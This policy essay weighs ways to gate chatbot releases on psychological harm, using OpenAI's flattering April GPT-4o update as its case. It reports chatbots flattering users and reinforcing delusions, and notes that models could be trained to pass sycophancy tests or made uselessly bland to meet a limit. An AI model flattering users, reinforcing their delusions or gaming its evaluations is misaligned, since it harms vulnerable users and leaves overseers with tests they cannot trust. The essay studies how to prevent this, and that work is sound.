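Frequent testing is expensive, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Under its framework, Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and if those gains could undermine the earlier decision that the model's risks were acceptable. To judge this, Google's staff look at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may also run lighter versions of the tests for specific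 dangers.

A company could defeat the purpose of such a rule, deliberately or by accident. Training a model specifically to persuade may not improve its mathematics or coding, so the update might not trigger a new assessment. A company could also test the model only on topics where people are hard to persuade.

The GPT-4o update would almost certainly have passed. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework just over a week earlier, but keeping it would probably have made no difference. Persuasion tests measure whether a model can persuade people of a position the researchers chose. A flattering model tends to adopt the user's position instead, so it might score lower than its predecessor.

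### A propensity threshold

*An Echo Chamber of One* contains the clearest published proposal for a test of behaviour. The paper, written by psychiatrists and computer scientists, recommends that companies make a model's release depend on its psychological safety as well as on its biological weapons and hacking risks. Developers would test each model for sycophancy, acting too much like a person and reinforcing delusions, and publish the results.

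Tests of how models respond to users who are developing delusions have existed since at least September 2025. In one, described in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), researchers put eight models through 16 simulated conversations with such users. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only 37% of the turns where one was appropriate. The paper does not set a score at which a company should withhold a model.

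As an illustration, suppose the current model reinforces delusions in 10% of test conversations, and the company will not release an update that does so in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

separate conversations with each version. A company can run that many in a day. A trial that looked for extra depression equivalent to 1,000 deaths would need tens of millions of people. But like OpenAI's mental-health tests, this one would grade only the model's replies.

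A rule that compares each update only with the last one would also allow a slow decline. Five updates, each four points worse than the last, would all pass, and the final model would be 20 points worse than the original. The company would need a fixed limit as well.

Companies could also train their models to pass. Moore and colleagues have published their test conversations, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train models on them. To limit this, an outside body could keep some test conversations secret. Measuring only one behaviour would also be a mistake, because a company could meet a limit on flattery by making its chatbot bland and unhelpful to people in danger. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic they tested, yet it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant tests, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The AI judge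 matched human judgements only 77.9% of the time, so a narrow pass or failure would mean little.

A propensity test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update before 24 April. Users noticed the change within days, so even a crude test of whether the model praised bad ideas should have found it. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch.

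### A reach threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a much simpler measure, the number of users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have extra duties, whatever technology they use. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce several risks from the service, including harm to users' mental wellbeing.

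Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the company to assess its own risks at least once a year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on them. The company sends the results to the Commission and a national regulator. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. That access could be particularly valuable for studying psychological harm, since companies hold most of the evidence.

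An advantage of counting users is that the duties can begin before anyone proves a product is harmful. But the count has to include the right users. OpenAI reported that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT to search the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of its users. They think it is unsettled whether the duties extend to ordinary conversation, though they see a case for treating conversation as a related system that OpenAI must assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision more narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation. On that reading, the law would not cover most emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

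A companion app with five million devoted users would not be covered, even if it did each of them more harm. China's draft rules would apply from one million registered users, a threshold that suits companion apps better.

Companies may also assess the wrong thing. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by Liberties and EPD of the reports that large platforms published in November 2025, found that the platforms still described risk mainly as the work of bad actors. The review covered elections and public debate, but the same focus would be a bigger mistake in assessing emotional reliance, where the product's own design is often the problem.

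The designation came 16 months after the GPT-4o update, too late to prevent it. Even if the duties had applied in 2025, OpenAI would probably not have made a special assessment. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance, so it would hardly have classed the update as likely to have a critical impact.

### An incident threshold

Medicines go through trials before anyone can sell them, but regulators keep monitoring them afterwards because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Doctors and patients report suspected reactions. Regulators pool these reports, look for unusual patterns and investigate. They may then add a warning, restrict the medicine or withdraw it.

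Several groups want something similar for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses government-run reporting systems, using American schemes for drugs and vaccines as examples. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report side effects. It argues that clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have the power to act but no information. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting reports directly from users.

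*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) comes closest to proposing a true threshold. It sorts each type of harm into phases, such as rare emergence and rapid expansion. When a harm passes into a worse phase, regulators could supervise companies more closely or order targeted audits. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) would give more weight to severity than to the number of reports, so that one grave incident could lead to action when many trivial ones would not. It also calls for evaluators who are financially independent of the companies, and for separate baselines by age group, because longer sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers.

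Reports alone can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many users came to no harm. Drug regulators partly avoid this problem by comparing reports with each other:

reporting ratio = (share of reports about this product that mention the harm) / (same share for other products).

Suppose 40 of 1,000 complaints about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about its rivals. The shares are 4% and 1%, so the ratio is 4. That would justify an investigation, but it would not prove that the chatbot caused the delusions. Newspaper stories about the chatbot could produce the same ratio by prompting its users to report delusions.

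Chatbots are also harder to monitor than pills. A patient can usually name the drug and the dose, but a ChatGPT user may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI admits that its release notes for the April update contained too little information. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), developers also mostly look for acute crises such as suicide and self-harm, and rarely track slower psychological effects.

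A company could avoid this trigger by defining incidents narrowly or making it hard to complain. It might also argue that it never meant its chatbot for patients. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to treat a mental disorder, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But people use general chatbots for their health anyway, so *Technological folie à deux* (2025) recommends monitoring whether or not a company intends its model for clinical use.

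Informal monitoring worked in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI noticed the problem through users' feedback and its own data about three days after the release began. A system that relied on doctors would have been far slower. Even the support group whose reports Morrin and colleagues analysed began collecting them more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the release.

OpenAI was also lucky that the flattery was so obvious. Complaints expose a sudden change much better than a fault that has been there all along. GPT-4o still reinforced delusions in half of the tests by Moore and colleagues, long after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

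### A lower tier with proportionate duties

A company could also keep its highest thresholds for catastrophes and add a lower level for harm that is serious but not catastrophic. Google does this for some dangers, though not for manipulation. When a model reaches one of these lower levels and outsiders could misuse it, Google develops safeguards, tests them and requires internal approval before release, but it doesn't require the full safety case needed at a critical level.

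A lower tier would suit much psychological harm, but Google's lower levels still depend on capability. The GPT-4o update would not have triggered them, for the same reason it would not have triggered the higher ones. A lower tier would have helped only if bad behaviour could trigger it.

No source cited here proposes a complete version of such a tier for psychological harm. A company might, for example, place an update in it if the update did clearly worse than a fixed standard on sycophancy tests, or if several expert testers objected. The company would then have to run longer conversations, ask outside clinicians to review them, and keep the update away from teenagers until that work was finished. If serious incidents followed the release, the company would restore the old version before investigating.

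OpenAI's promises after the withdrawal go some way towards this. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when other results looked good, and might offer some updates to volunteers first. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update before its release. But the company did not set a score or number of objections that would require it to stop a launch, so a manager under pressure to release could still overrule the testers.

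A company that wants to do little could call a weak response "proportionate", or keep a harm in a lower tier when it belongs in a higher one. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the company to state in advance what would move a harm up. Releasing an update to a few people first isn't enough by itself, either. OpenAI tested the flattering version on a small group of users before its wider release, and went ahead because they liked it.
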